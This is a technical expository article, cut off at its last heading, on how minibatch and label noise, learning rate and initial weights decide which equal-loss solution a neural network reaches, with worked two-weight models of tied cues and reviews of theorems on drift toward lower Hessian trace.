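# How training noise and large learning rates choose among equal-loss solutions of a neural network

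## Equal-loss solutions, tied cues and the random parts of a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels in a collection of examples. Many different settings of the weights can usually achieve this match in a large network, and two settings that fit the examples equally well may produce different outputs for new inputs. Which setting training reaches depends on where the weights start and on how large and how random each update is. Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure's tendency to reach some settings rather than others its implicit bias.

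### Loss and noisy gradient descent

The training loss measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. Write θ for the list of all D weights, fᵢ(θ) for the network's output on example i, and yᵢ for the label of that example. With n examples and squared error, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by using a random batch of B examples at each step instead of all n training examples. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it at any single step, and this error is called minibatch noise. For batches much smaller than the training set, its typical size falls as 1/√B.

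A network interpolates its training data when it fits every label exactly. This normally takes overparametrization, meaning more weights than the labels can determine. Language models rarely reach this point in pre-training, because they see more text than they can memorize, but fine-tuning on a small dataset comes much closer. Example i contributes (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇fᵢ to the gradient, up to a constant, where fᵢ is the network's output and yᵢ is the label. At an interpolating solution every contribution is zero, so the minibatch noise is also zero and SGD stops moving. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) points out that the final network then depends heavily on the initial weights. The paper studies SGD with label noise, in which every step adds a fresh random amount to the label before computing the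 gradient. No output can match a label that keeps changing, so the weights keep moving after the loss on the true labels has reached zero.

### The minimizer manifold

Interpolation means solving n equations, fᵢ(θ) = yᵢ, in D unknowns. In three dimensions, one equation typically leaves a surface and two leave a curve. Likewise, n independent equations in D unknowns leave a set of dimension D − n. A small step v away from a solution changes the output on example i by ∇fᵢ · v, so it leaves every output unchanged when v is perpendicular to all n gradients. The equations are independent when the Jacobian, the matrix with these gradients as its rows, has rank n, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. The n conditions on v then leave D − n free directions. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, use this rank condition to conclude that the solutions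 form a smooth manifold of dimension D − n.

The condition is mild. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for networks built from smooth functions, an arbitrarily small change to the labels is always enough to make the solution set smooth and of this dimension, though the set might be empty. It is certain to contain solutions when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples and each unit applies a suitable function. When each example has b outputs, the dimension becomes D − bn (*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, 2020). A network with a million weights and ten outputs, fitted to 50,000 examples, would therefore have 500,000 directions in which it can move without changing its training outputs.

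The full set of solutions may consist of several disconnected pieces, and "minimizer manifold" refers to one connected, smooth piece. This manifold is partly an idealization for classifiers, because they usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which with fixed class labels approaches zero but does not reach it at any finite weights.

Solutions on the same manifold have the same loss but can differ in how steeply the loss rises around them. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Their sum is the Hessian trace, and the largest is the sharpness. This is the usual meaning of "sharpness" in work on large learning rates, but Li, Wang and Arora use the word for the trace.

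For example, a model with weights u and v and output u·v·x, trained on a single example with x = 1 and label 1, has loss ½(uv − 1)². The solutions form the hyperbola uv = 1, whose two branches are separate minimizer manifolds. At any point on either branch, the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²), with eigenvalue 0 along the curve and u² + v² across it. The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at u = v = 1 and about 16 at u = 4, v = ¼, so the loss forms a valley with a level floor and walls that steepen toward both ends. Trace and sharpness are equal here only because there is one training example. Cooper showed that with n examples and a full-rank Jacobian, the Hessian on the manifold has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zeros.

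### Two cues that fit equally well

Every point on that hyperbola gives the same function, x, so moving along it does not change the model's behaviour. Moving between equal-loss solutions can change behaviour when the data contain tied cues, which are two input features that predict the labels equally well.

Suppose each label s is +1 or −1, and each input consists of two numbers, x₁ = a₁s and x₂ = a₂s, with positive scales a₁ and a₂. The inputs might be photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand; x₁ then measures the shape of the animal and x₂ the background. The simplest model is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals s(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂). It fits every label exactly when

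a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1.

All the training photographs impose this same equation, however many there are, so the rows of the Jacobian are equal up to sign, its rank is 1, and the solutions form a line. A solution's position on the line is p = a₁w₁, the fraction of the prediction that comes from the first cue. The model uses only the animal at p = 1 and only the background at p = 0, and the training loss is zero at both ends and everywhere between them.

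For a photograph of a cow on sand, x₁ = a₁ but x₂ = −a₂, so the output is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The trained model classifies the photograph as a cow if p is above ½ and as a camel if p is below ½, even though models with different values of p give the same outputs on photographs like the training ones.

Experiments on real networks also train where the cues agree and test where they conflict. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network learned to classify images that carried both a symbol and a low-level pattern, each sufficient for the label. When 23% of the test images carried the wrong pattern, its accuracy was about 76%, close to what a classifier would get from the pattern alone. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used image sets in which pairs of features, such as shape and texture, were correlated, up to perfect correlation,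 for a similar purpose.

The cues that a network chooses between can also be rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them correctly, while invalid strings broke both rules. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy by counting or by checking the nesting. When tested on strings that were balanced in number but wrongly nested, such as ")(", some networks accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. Such differences do not show up in the training loss. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), an experiment with two competing grammatical rules, runs had similar loss and similar accuracy on familiar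 sentence types but behaved differently on new types.

### What is random in a run

A computer's random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. The initial weights are drawn once, before training begins, while other draws act during training. The order of the data determines which examples share a batch, and so produces the minibatch noise. Label noise, if the procedure includes it, is drawn again at every step. Dropout also draws a new mask at every step, which switches off a random subset of the network's units. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists data augmentation, which randomly alters the training inputs, as another source of randomness.

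Random seeds do not control hardware rounding. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and because each addition rounds its result, the totals can differ in their last digits. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained an image generator 24 times with identical seeds. Rounding alone made the final weights differ by typically 5–6% of their overall size, but the measured image quality barely changed.

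Programs differ in which random parts of training the "seed" controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and dropout masks but was never passed to the data shuffler, so all three runs in each comparison saw the examples in the same order. A claim that a result held "across three seeds" therefore needs checking to see what varied between the runs.

### Three fates of a tie

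A tie between two cues is settled if it ends the same way in every run, whatever the seed. Otherwise, the initial weights may determine each cue's share, so that runs differ only if their initial weights do. Or the noise during training may determine the shares, so that even runs from identical initial weights end differently.

The weighted-sum model can show all of these. Set both scales to 1. Under plain gradient descent every example gives the same gradient, w₁ + w₂ − 1, for both weights, whichever label it carries. The two weights therefore always move by equal amounts, their difference never changes, and the final share is

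p = ½ + ½(w₁ − w₂), with w₁ and w₂ at their initial values.

Here the initial weights break the tie. A start at (0.3, 0.1) leads to p = 0.6, and a start at (0.1, 0.3) leads to p = 0.4. Data order has no influence because all batches are equivalent.

If every step adds independent random noise with standard deviation ησ to each weight, the loss pulls the sum w₁ + w₂ back toward 1, but nothing pulls back the difference, which follows a random walk. The noise therefore determines how runs from the same start divide the sum between the two weights. After T steps, each weight's share varies across these runs with a standard deviation of about ησ√(T/2).

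In the final case, weight decay replaces the kicks and shrinks both weights by a small fraction at every step. Their difference decays toward zero from any start, so every run ends at p = ½. The tie is settled only in the sense that the share is the same each time, since neither cue ends up with the larger share.

To find out what happens to a tie between cues in a real network, one can train it with the same initial weights and new noise, then with the same noise and new initial weights, and record each cue's share in both cases.

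| Fate of the tie | Same initial weights, new noise | Same noise, new initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | share unchanged | share unchanged |
| Fixed by the initial weights | share unchanged | share changes |
| Decided by the noise | share changes | share may change or not |

Each random factor in a training run needs its own seed. If every factor varies at once and the analyst attributes the spread in results to one of them, all factors will appear to matter about equally, according to *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024). Holding the other factors at one setting avoids that error, but a different setting might have given a different answer. A full grid, which pairs every initial-weight seed with every noise seed, guards against both problems. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues ran such a grid on BERT, an early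 language model, for each of three tasks. They paired 25 sets of initial weights for the final layer with 25 data orders, for 625 runs per task. A design with fewer runs varies one seed at a time. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five language models differed only in their initial weights, five only in data order and five in both.

The grid also needs repeated runs with nothing varied, to show how much variation rounding causes by itself. It is better suited to testing whether a source of randomness matters than to measuring its share of the variation. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found that after long training, changing one initial weight by 0.1% makes two runs disagree almost as much as using new seeds does, so there may be no fixed total variation to divide among the sources.

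The parentheses experiment used a grid of this kind, training each of 18 configurations without dropout on every combination of five sets of initial weights and three data orders. All 60 single-layer networks with weight decay learned to count, so the seeds did not change which rule they learned. In deeper networks, the rule could depend on the seed for the initial weights or the seed for the data order. In the most extreme cases, changing one seed moved accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

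### Deterministic is weaker than settled

Theoretical papers on noise often establish only the first column of the table. Li, Wang and Arora proved that, with label noise and a learning rate tending to zero, the weights drift slowly along the minimizer manifold on a path with no random term, so two runs from the same initial weights end together. Runs from different initial weights may end apart, because the drift leads downhill in the Hessian trace. If the trace has two separate low points along the manifold, a run that starts near one will not end at the other. With noise of equal strength in all directions, the same analysis leaves a random walk along the manifold, so even runs from the same initial weights can end apart.

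Li, Wang and Arora did prove more for one model, a weighted sum in which each weight is a difference of two squares, u² − v². If only a few inputs matter and there are enough examples, label noise leads training from almost any initial weights to the same function. But the theorem assumes that the inputs are independent random draws, which excludes tied cues almost by construction.

Blanc and colleagues saw similar behaviour in small networks fitted to 12 points in the plane. Five runs without label noise, each from a different random start, produced visibly different curves through all the points, while ten runs with label noise all ended at simple curves of much the same shape. These networks took a single number as input, so they had no choice between cues.

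## How label noise moves a trained network toward flatter solutions

Once a network fits its training data, label noise makes the weights jitter at random near the minimizer manifold. Although the noise averages to zero, the jitter across the manifold produces a small, steady push along it, toward places where the loss rises less steeply on either side. Blanc and colleagues identified this effect, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, still describes label noise as causing fluctuation across the manifold with a slower drift along it.

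### A valley with uneven walls

Suppose a model has only two weights, s and x, and its loss is

L(s, x) = ½h(s)x².

The loss is zero along the whole line x = 0, which is the minimizer manifold. The weight s gives the position along the valley floor, and h(s) is the curvature of the walls at that position. On the floor, h is the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it is also the Hessian trace. A step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

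x ← x − ηh(s)x

s ← s − ½ηh′(s)x².

The first line pulls x back to the floor, at x = 0. The second moves s toward smaller h whenever x is not zero, and it does so on either wall because x is squared. Without noise, x soon reaches zero and s stops moving.

Label noise keeps x away from zero. An error ε in the label of example i changes the weights by ηε∇fᵢ. If ε has variance σ², these changes have covariance η²σ² times the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ over the examples. At an interpolating solution this average equals the Hessian, because the only other term in the Hessian is proportional to fᵢ − yᵢ, which is zero there. The changes are therefore largest in the directions where the loss curves most, and they have no component along the manifold.

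In the valley, each kick to x has variance η²σ²h, so near the floor

x ← (1 − ηh)x + kick.

This is a discrete form of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which independent random kicks compete with a pull toward a centre that grows in proportion to the distance. The variance V of x settles at the value where the kicks add as much as the pull removes:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²h, which gives V = ησ²/(2 − ηh).

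For small η this is about ησ²/2, whatever the value of h. Steep walls bring stronger kicks and a stronger pull, and the two effects cancel. Putting this average value of x² into the update for s gives the average movement per step:

−½ηh′(s) × ½ησ² = −¼η²σ²h′(s).

The push is tiny, but it has the same direction at every step, so over η⁻² steps it adds up to a distance that does not depend on η. The kicks also have a small random component along the valley whenever x is not zero. Its size is about η^1.5, the learning rate times a displacement of order √η. Random movements add up only as the square root of the number of steps, so over the same η⁻² steps they amount to about √η, which vanishes as the learning rate shrinks. The drift therefore becomes deterministic at small learning rates.

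The same calculation works for a real network, where many directions lead across the manifold. At a displacement ξ from a solution, the gradient is approximately

Hξ + ½∇³L(ξ, ξ),

where H is the Hessian and ∇³L contains the third derivatives of the loss. The linear term produces an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process in the directions across the manifold. The fluctuations have the same variance, ησ²/2, in each of these directions and are uncorrelated between them, so the average of the second term is ¼ησ²∇tr H, where tr H is the Hessian trace. The pull toward the manifold cancels the part of this push that points across it. Nothing opposes the part that points along it, so the weights drift downhill in the trace by ¼η²σ² times its slope per step.

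### Following two weights exactly

The model u·v·x from the previous section, with its solutions along the hyperbola uv = 1, shows the same drift without any approximation. Write r = uv − 1 − ε for the gap between the output and the noisy label. One step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. Squaring both and subtracting gives

u² − v² ← (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²).

The terms proportional to r cancel, leaving only a dependence on r². As long as ηr is small, every step with a nonzero r shrinks the gap between u² and v², whether the label error was positive or negative. On the branch where both weights are positive, the weights move toward u = v = 1, where the trace u² + v² is lowest, at 2. Without label noise, r is zero at every solution, so the gap there does not change.

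With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the gap shrinks by about one part in 10,000 per step, so it takes roughly 10,000 steps to fall to a third of its size. The product uv recovers from a disturbance in about 50 steps near u = v = 1. Halving the learning rate doubles this recovery time but quadruples the time the gap takes to shrink.

At larger learning rates, fluctuations in uv add noticeably to r². Near the manifold, the average of r² is about σ²/(1 − ηh/2), with h = u² + v². Near the balanced solution, where h = 2, the gap therefore shrinks at the rate η²σ²/(1 − η). *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives the rate a²σ²/(1 − a) for a two-factor model with step size a, and notes that continuous-time analyses miss the factor 1/(1 − a).

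### From a short stretch to a stationary point

Blanc and colleagues proved that the drift exists in general, but only over a short distance. In their proof, training starts within about η^0.5 of an interpolating solution. If the trace slopes along the manifold at that solution, then after η^−1.6 steps the weights have moved at least a constant times η^0.4, and the trace has fallen by a similar amount. The exponent 0.4 comes from drifting η² per step for η^−1.6 steps. If the trace has no slope there, the weights stay within η^0.44 of the solution for all of those steps. Both results hold with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as η falls.

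The distance η^0.4 tends to zero with the learning rate. The two exponents are also close. At η = 0.0001, η^0.4 is 0.025 and η^0.44 is 0.017, so whether the theorem separates the two cases at practical learning rates depends on the unstated constants. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, add that the guaranteed movement is too small to affect a network's predictions.

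They extended the result by joining many short stretches together. Near a chosen reference point, they showed, the weights follow ordinary gradient descent on a modified loss,

L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B,

plus Ornstein–Uhlenbeck fluctuations and a small error. Here B is the batch size and R is a penalty on curvature, close to a quarter of the Hessian trace when η is small. At the end of each stretch they picked a new reference point and proved that the modified loss had fallen by at least a fixed amount. It has only a limited distance to fall, so the process must eventually bring the weights near a stationary point, where the gradient of the modified loss is almost zero.

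Because λ is small, every minimizer of L is nearly stationary for L + λR, so a theorem about stationary points of that function alone would show almost nothing about curvature. Damian and colleagues therefore proved the result for L/λ + R, where the curvature penalty R is not scaled down by λ. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially as η shrinks and the required accuracy increases.

The guarantee is only that the weights reach a stationary point at some moment during training, and they might later leave it. That point also need not be the flattest solution, so runs from different initial weights may still end at different equal-loss solutions.

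The formula for λ shows how training settings change the strength of the effect. Doubling the learning rate doubles λ, and doubling the batch size halves it. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, multiplies λ by 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at the common setting β = 0.9.

### Large steps and large eigenvalues

The penalty of Damian and colleagues is

R = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − ηH/2).

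The logarithm of a matrix acts on each eigenvalue separately. With eigenvalues h₁, h₂ and so on, the penalty is therefore a sum,

R = Σᵢ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + η²hᵢ³/48 + …).

The first term gives a quarter of the trace. The other terms are negligible at small learning rates, but they grow with η and increase faster than linearly with the eigenvalue.

In the valley example, the variance of x was ησ²/(2 − ηh), which is close to ησ²/2 only while ηh is small. Once the curvature h exceeds 1/η, each step overshoots the floor and lands on the opposite wall. As h approaches 2/η, the overshoot becomes almost as large as the original displacement, so the effect of a noise kick takes many steps to die away. Fluctuations in that direction grow, and so does the push toward lower curvature.

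Suppose η = 0.1, so the limit 2/η is 20. One solution has nonzero eigenvalues 10 and 10, and another has 19 and 1. Both have a trace of 20, so the small-step formula gives each a penalty of 5. The full formula gives about 6.9 for the first and 15.2 for the second. A larger learning rate can therefore favor one solution over another with the same trace.

As the learning rate approaches 2 divided by the sharpness, the term for the largest eigenvalue outgrows all the others, and R behaves increasingly like a penalty on sharpness alone. The proof doesn't cover this limit, because it requires the learning rate to stay a fixed margin below that value.

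### Noise across the manifold and noise along it

Li, Wang and Arora derived the whole path of the weights over T/η² steps, with T fixed, in the limit where the learning rate η tends to zero. On this time scale, the pull toward the manifold becomes infinitely strong, which makes the weights hard to follow directly. The researchers instead tracked the solution that the current weights would reach if the noise stopped and training continued in infinitely small steps. The pull does not change this solution, so only the slow movement along the manifold remains. The method adapts a 1991 theorem by Katzenberger.

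The resulting equation holds for noise of any shape and separates its effects by direction. Tangent noise moves the weights randomly along the manifold, and a correction term keeps this movement on the curved surface. Normal noise moves the weights off the manifold. The pull cancels this movement, but the fluctuations still produce an average push, as in the valley. Any correlation between the tangent and normal noise adds another push.

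Label noise is purely normal, with covariance σ²H. The random term therefore disappears, and the position Y on the manifold follows an ordinary differential equation,

dY/dt = −¼σ²∇tr H(Y),

where t counts steps in units of 1/η² and ∇ takes only the slope along the manifold.

Isotropic noise, which has equal strength in every direction, has a different effect. In the valley, each kick to x now has variance η²σ² whatever the curvature. The fluctuations settle at a variance of about ησ²/(2h), so they are larger where the valley is wide. Multiplying this variance by the slope h′ gives a push proportional to h′/h, which is the slope of ln h. With several directions across the manifold, the push lowers the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of their product, the pseudo-determinant. Halving an eigenvalue of 100 lowers this sum as much as halving one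 of 0.01, whereas the first change lowers the trace 10,000 times as much as the second.

The other difference is that isotropic noise also moves s directly, producing a random walk along the floor with a spread of about σ√T after T/η² steps. A smaller learning rate does not reduce this spread relative to the push, because both act on the same time scale. If the floor has a finite length, the weights eventually visit each position in proportion to the valley's width there, 1/√h. A stretch with curvature 2 is then only about 2.8 times as likely as an equally long stretch with curvature 16. Label noise would instead move every run toward lower curvature until h stopped falling.

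Noise therefore selects among equal-loss solutions most reliably when it has no component along the manifold. Isotropic noise favours flat regions on average, but individual runs vary. Experiments in *Shape Matters* (2020) are consistent with this. In a model that squares its weights, SGD with label noise generalized well from arbitrary initial weights, while SGD with Gaussian noise did not.

Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) derived the deterministic flow for label noise as a special case of a broader theorem in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*. They found that ordinary minibatch noise, which vanishes where the network fits every example, produces no movement on the same time scale.

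Label noise always pushes the weights down the slope of the same function, the trace, so it leads them to a resting place. With noise of another shape, the penalty that the weights descend can change as they move, so they may never settle, even if the push has no randomness. Damian and colleagues built a model with six weights and thirteen training examples, some of which contradict each other, so the minibatch noise never disappears. In simulation, two of the weights circled indefinitely. At each quarter of the circle, a different one of the other four weights fluctuated most, and its fluctuations pushed the pair on to the next quarter.

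### Conditions that real networks break

The theorem of Li, Wang and Arora assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives and that its minimizers form a smooth manifold. The Hessian must have the same rank everywhere on the manifold, so that the number of curved directions stays constant. Training must start close enough to the manifold for gradient descent with tiny steps to reach it, and the learning rate must tend to zero. Damian and colleagues allow larger learning rates but also assume a smooth model and a start near a solution.

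The theorem of Blanc and colleagues does not directly apply to many networks because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which break the smoothness condition. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so it has a kink at zero. Proofs for particular architectures are also still limited. For example, *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) leaves non-linear units and classification to future work.

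Most language-model pre-training does not meet the requirement that a solution be nearby, and neither does training a classifier on fixed labels with the cross-entropy loss. Label noise helps classifiers meet it. If each label in a two-class problem flips with probability p, the expected loss is lowest at a finite output, ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 1.39 for p = 0.2. Damian and colleagues extended their theorem to this case.

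The effect of label noise also depends on the optimizer. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) point out that practitioners now rarely use plain SGD, and that most use adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. They proved that, with label noise, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries instead of the trace. Label noise therefore still causes a drift under Adam, but the network may end up at a different solution than it would under SGD.

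The constant-rank condition can fail at the points toward which the drift moves the weights. In the model that Li, Wang and Arora used to prove sparse recovery, the trace is lowest where most weights are zero. If only k weights remain nonzero, the Hessian has at most k nonzero eigenvalues, fewer than the n it has elsewhere on the manifold. These end points lie on the manifold's boundary, where the limiting equation is not defined, and the proof uses a separate argument to show that the weights converge to the right end point.

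### Label noise in trained networks

Blanc and colleagues tested the drift on a smooth model for which its endpoint is known. The task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, meaning that all its columns can be built from five independent ones. The data were 2,500 random weighted sums of the matrix's entries, too few to determine an arbitrary matrix of that size. The model represented the matrix as UUᵀ, and U started as the identity matrix, which has full rank. In this model the expected Hessian trace is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of U, and minimizing that sum favours low-rank matrices.

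Training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise. The error on new measurements levelled off at a high value without label noise but fell to zero with it. This took much longer than the fall in training error, and the time scaled as 1/η², as the theory predicts.

Their small ReLU networks, which fitted a curve through 12 points, showed the same two stages despite the kinks. The training loss approached zero early, and the fitted curve then kept getting shorter. Its final length was about 4.3 with label noise and about 5.2 without it. A separate proof supports this result by showing that if the curve switches between bending upward and bending downward more often than the data require, a small change to the weights can lower the trace while preserving the fit.

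Blanc and colleagues found no such simplification in networks with only one trainable layer. When that layer is the output layer, the output is linear in the trainable weights, so its gradients never change and the trace is the same at every solution. The same is true of the weighted sum of two cues in the previous section, so label noise does not favor one share over another.

Damian and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary practice. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and began from solutions that fitted the training data but generalized poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. To make a worse one, they copied every image ten times, blanked out a random 10% of the pixels in each copy and assigned random labels. They trained the network until it memorized these 500,000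 images, then trained it on the real data, which gave a test accuracy of 48%.

From each starting point, the researchers ran SGD with batches of 256 images and a 20% probability of flipping each label. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), or about 195,000 steps. They used neither weight decay nor data augmentation, which could have improved the network by other means.

The network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random initial weights when it started from the full-batch solution, and came within one percentage point of it when it started from the deliberately bad solution. The estimated trace fell in both cases and correlated strongly with test accuracy. Larger learning rates strengthened the effect. The results are medians over three seeds.

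Both starting networks had finished training on smoothed labels, which mix the correct class with the others in fixed proportions. The expected loss was therefore the same before and after the switch to random flips, so the improvement did not come from a new objective. This strengthens the case that randomness played a role. The correlation with the trace is weaker evidence about the cause, because other properties of the network changed over the same 1,000 epochs.

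## Which of two tied cues label noise favours, worked out exactly

In the weighted-sum model, label noise favours neither cue, because the Hessian trace is the same at every solution. Squaring the weights changes this. Let the output be u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, which on the training data equals

f = s(a₁u₁² + a₂u₂²),

where s is again the label and the scales a₁ and a₂ are the amplitudes of the two cues. This model is almost as simple as linear regression, but its gradients depend on the weights, as they do in a deep network.

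The model fits every label when a₁u₁² + a₂u₂² = 1. The solutions form an ellipse, and the share of the first cue is p = a₁u₁². At a solution the Hessian is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, and the entries of ∇f are 2sa₁u₁ and 2sa₂u₂. The trace is therefore

tr H = 4(a₁²u₁² + a₂²u₂²) = 4[a₁p + a₂(1 − p)].

This expression is the two-cue case of a formula that Li, Wang and Arora derived for a similar model with any number of inputs. At small learning rates, its slope shows which cue gains.

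### Equal amplitudes

If both amplitudes equal a, the trace is 4a all along the ellipse, and there is no slope to follow. The exact update shows that nothing else breaks the tie either. Let ε be the error in the label and r = s(f − s − ε) the gap between the output and the noisy label. One step of SGD multiplies u₁ by 1 − 2ηa₁r and u₂ by 1 − 2ηa₂r. With equal amplitudes these factors are identical, whatever the label error, the data order or the learning rate. The ratio of the weights never changes, and the final share is

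p = u₁²/(u₁² + u₂²), with u₁ and u₂ at their initial values.

Initial weights of (0.3, 0.1) lead to p = 0.9, and (0.1, 0.3) leads to p = 0.1. In the weighted-sum model, the same starts gave 0.6 and 0.4. The share in that model depends on the difference between the initial weights, so smaller weights bring it closer to an even split. Here only their ratio matters, so scaling both down by the same factor makes no difference. If both weights are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, about 41% of runs end with one cue supplying more than 90% of the prediction.

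Measuring loss and curvature would not reveal this spread. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in models of this type with very many inputs, quantities such as the loss and the scaled Hessian trace follow nearly the same path in every run, even when the learning rate is not small. But with equal amplitudes the trace is the same at every share, so two runs could match on both measures and still rely on different cues.

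### Unequal amplitudes

Now let a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. The trace becomes 4(1 + p), which is 8 when the model uses only the first cue and 4 when it uses only the second. Label noise therefore moves the model toward the weaker cue. This happens because the output is more sensitive to the stronger cue's weight. At equal shares, the slope of the output with respect to each weight is proportional to the square root of that cue's amplitude, so the loss rises more steeply around a solution that relies on the stronger cue.

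The update confirms this. If both weights are positive, one step changes ln u₁ − 2 ln u₂ by about −4η²r², since the terms proportional to r cancel as they did in the u·v·x model. Averaged over the noise, the share changes per step by

−8η²σ² p(1 − p)/(1 + p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the label errors. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the share of the stronger cue falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in about 8,200 steps. The rate is also zero at p = 1, but a run stays there only if u₂ is exactly zero. From almost any initial weights, then, the tie ends the same way.

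Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022) study a version of this case in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*. They consider one training example with two features and derive a condition for which features keep nonzero weight. When both features are positive, only the smaller one satisfies this condition. When they are equal, neither does, and the paper excludes equal features as "pathological".

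The same paper explains the preference in terms of the lasso, a regression method that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Write βₖ = uₖ² for the coefficient of feature k. The paper shows that label noise makes the coefficients follow a noisy descent on the squared error plus a multiple of Σ hₖβₖ, where hₖ is the average square of feature k. For the two cues this sum is a₁²β₁ + a₂²β₂, or a₁p + a₂(1 − p), which is a quarter of the trace. It is lowest when the weaker cue supplies the whole prediction. An ordinary lasso has no weights hₖ, so its penalty is β₁ + β₂ = p/a₁ + (1 − p)/a₂, which is lowest when the stronger cue supplies the whole prediction.

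The result therefore depends on the units of the inputs. Rescaling every feature to the same variance before training, as practitioners often do, would make the amplitudes equal here, so label noise would no longer favour either cue.

### Small initial weights favour the stronger cue

Without noise, gradient descent from small weights does the opposite. While the output is far below the label, each weight grows at a relative rate proportional to its cue's amplitude. With amplitudes 2 and 1, u₁ grows exponentially at twice the rate of u₂, so it fits the labels before u₂ has grown much. If both weights start at α and the steps are very small, u₁/α equals (u₂/α)² throughout training. Combining this with the condition for a perfect fit gives the final share.

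| Initial value of both weights | Final share of the stronger cue |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

At the large starting values, the output begins above the label, so training shrinks the weights, and the weight on the stronger cue shrinks faster.

With small initial weights and label noise, the model therefore relies first on the stronger cue and later on the weaker one. Starting from α = 0.01 with η = 0.01, it fits the labels within a few hundred steps, almost entirely through the stronger cue. Label noise with σ = 1 then takes about 11,500 more steps to reduce that cue's share to one half, after which the weaker cue dominates. An experimenter who stopped when the loss levelled off would report the opposite result from one who kept training past this point.

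### Cubed weights and the convexity rule

With cubes instead of squares and both amplitudes equal to 1, the output is s(u₁³ + u₂³) and the share is p = u₁³. The slope of the output with respect to u₁ is now 3u₁² in size, so the trace is

9(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴) = 9[p^(4/3) + (1 − p)^(4/3)].

This is 9 when the model uses one cue and about 7.14 at an even split. If both weights start positive, label noise moves every run toward p = ½, however uneven the start. If a weight starts negative, the drift along the manifold stalls where that weight reaches zero.

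The squared and cubed models can represent the same predictions on these data, and both treat the cues alike. They differ in how the trace depends on the share. If the output uses the k-th power of each weight, the trace is

k²[p^q + (1 − p)^q], with q = 2 − 2/k.

The exponent q is 0 for the weighted sum, 1 for squares and 4/3 for cubes. The shape of this curve determines what happens to a tie between equal cues:

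- If the penalty is strictly convex in the share, it curves upward everywhere. Its value at ½ is then below the average of its values at p and 1 − p. By symmetry those two values are equal, so ½ is the only minimum and every run drifts to an even split.
- If the penalty is linear and symmetric, it is constant. The noise leaves the share where the initial weights put it.
- If the penalty is strictly concave, it curves downward everywhere, so it is highest at ½ and lowest at the two ends. Each run moves toward one cue, and chance decides which.

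A power of 3/2 with positive weights is an example of the concave case, with a trace of 2.25 at either end and about 2.83 in the middle. At a small learning rate, a run drifts toward the first cue if it reaches the manifold at p = 0.51 and toward the second if it reaches it at p = 0.49, so the randomness in the outcome comes from the initial weights. At larger learning rates, random fluctuations can also carry a run across the midpoint.

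Zou and Hastie (2005) proved a version of this rule for regression in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They showed that a strictly convex penalty gives identical features equal coefficients. The lasso penalty is convex but not strictly convex, and any division of the same total between two identical features is equally good. The paper also discusses penalties that raise each coefficient to a power between 1 and 2, which always keep every feature in the model. The cubed model's exponent of 4/3 lies in this range.

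### What symmetry implies for any kind of noise

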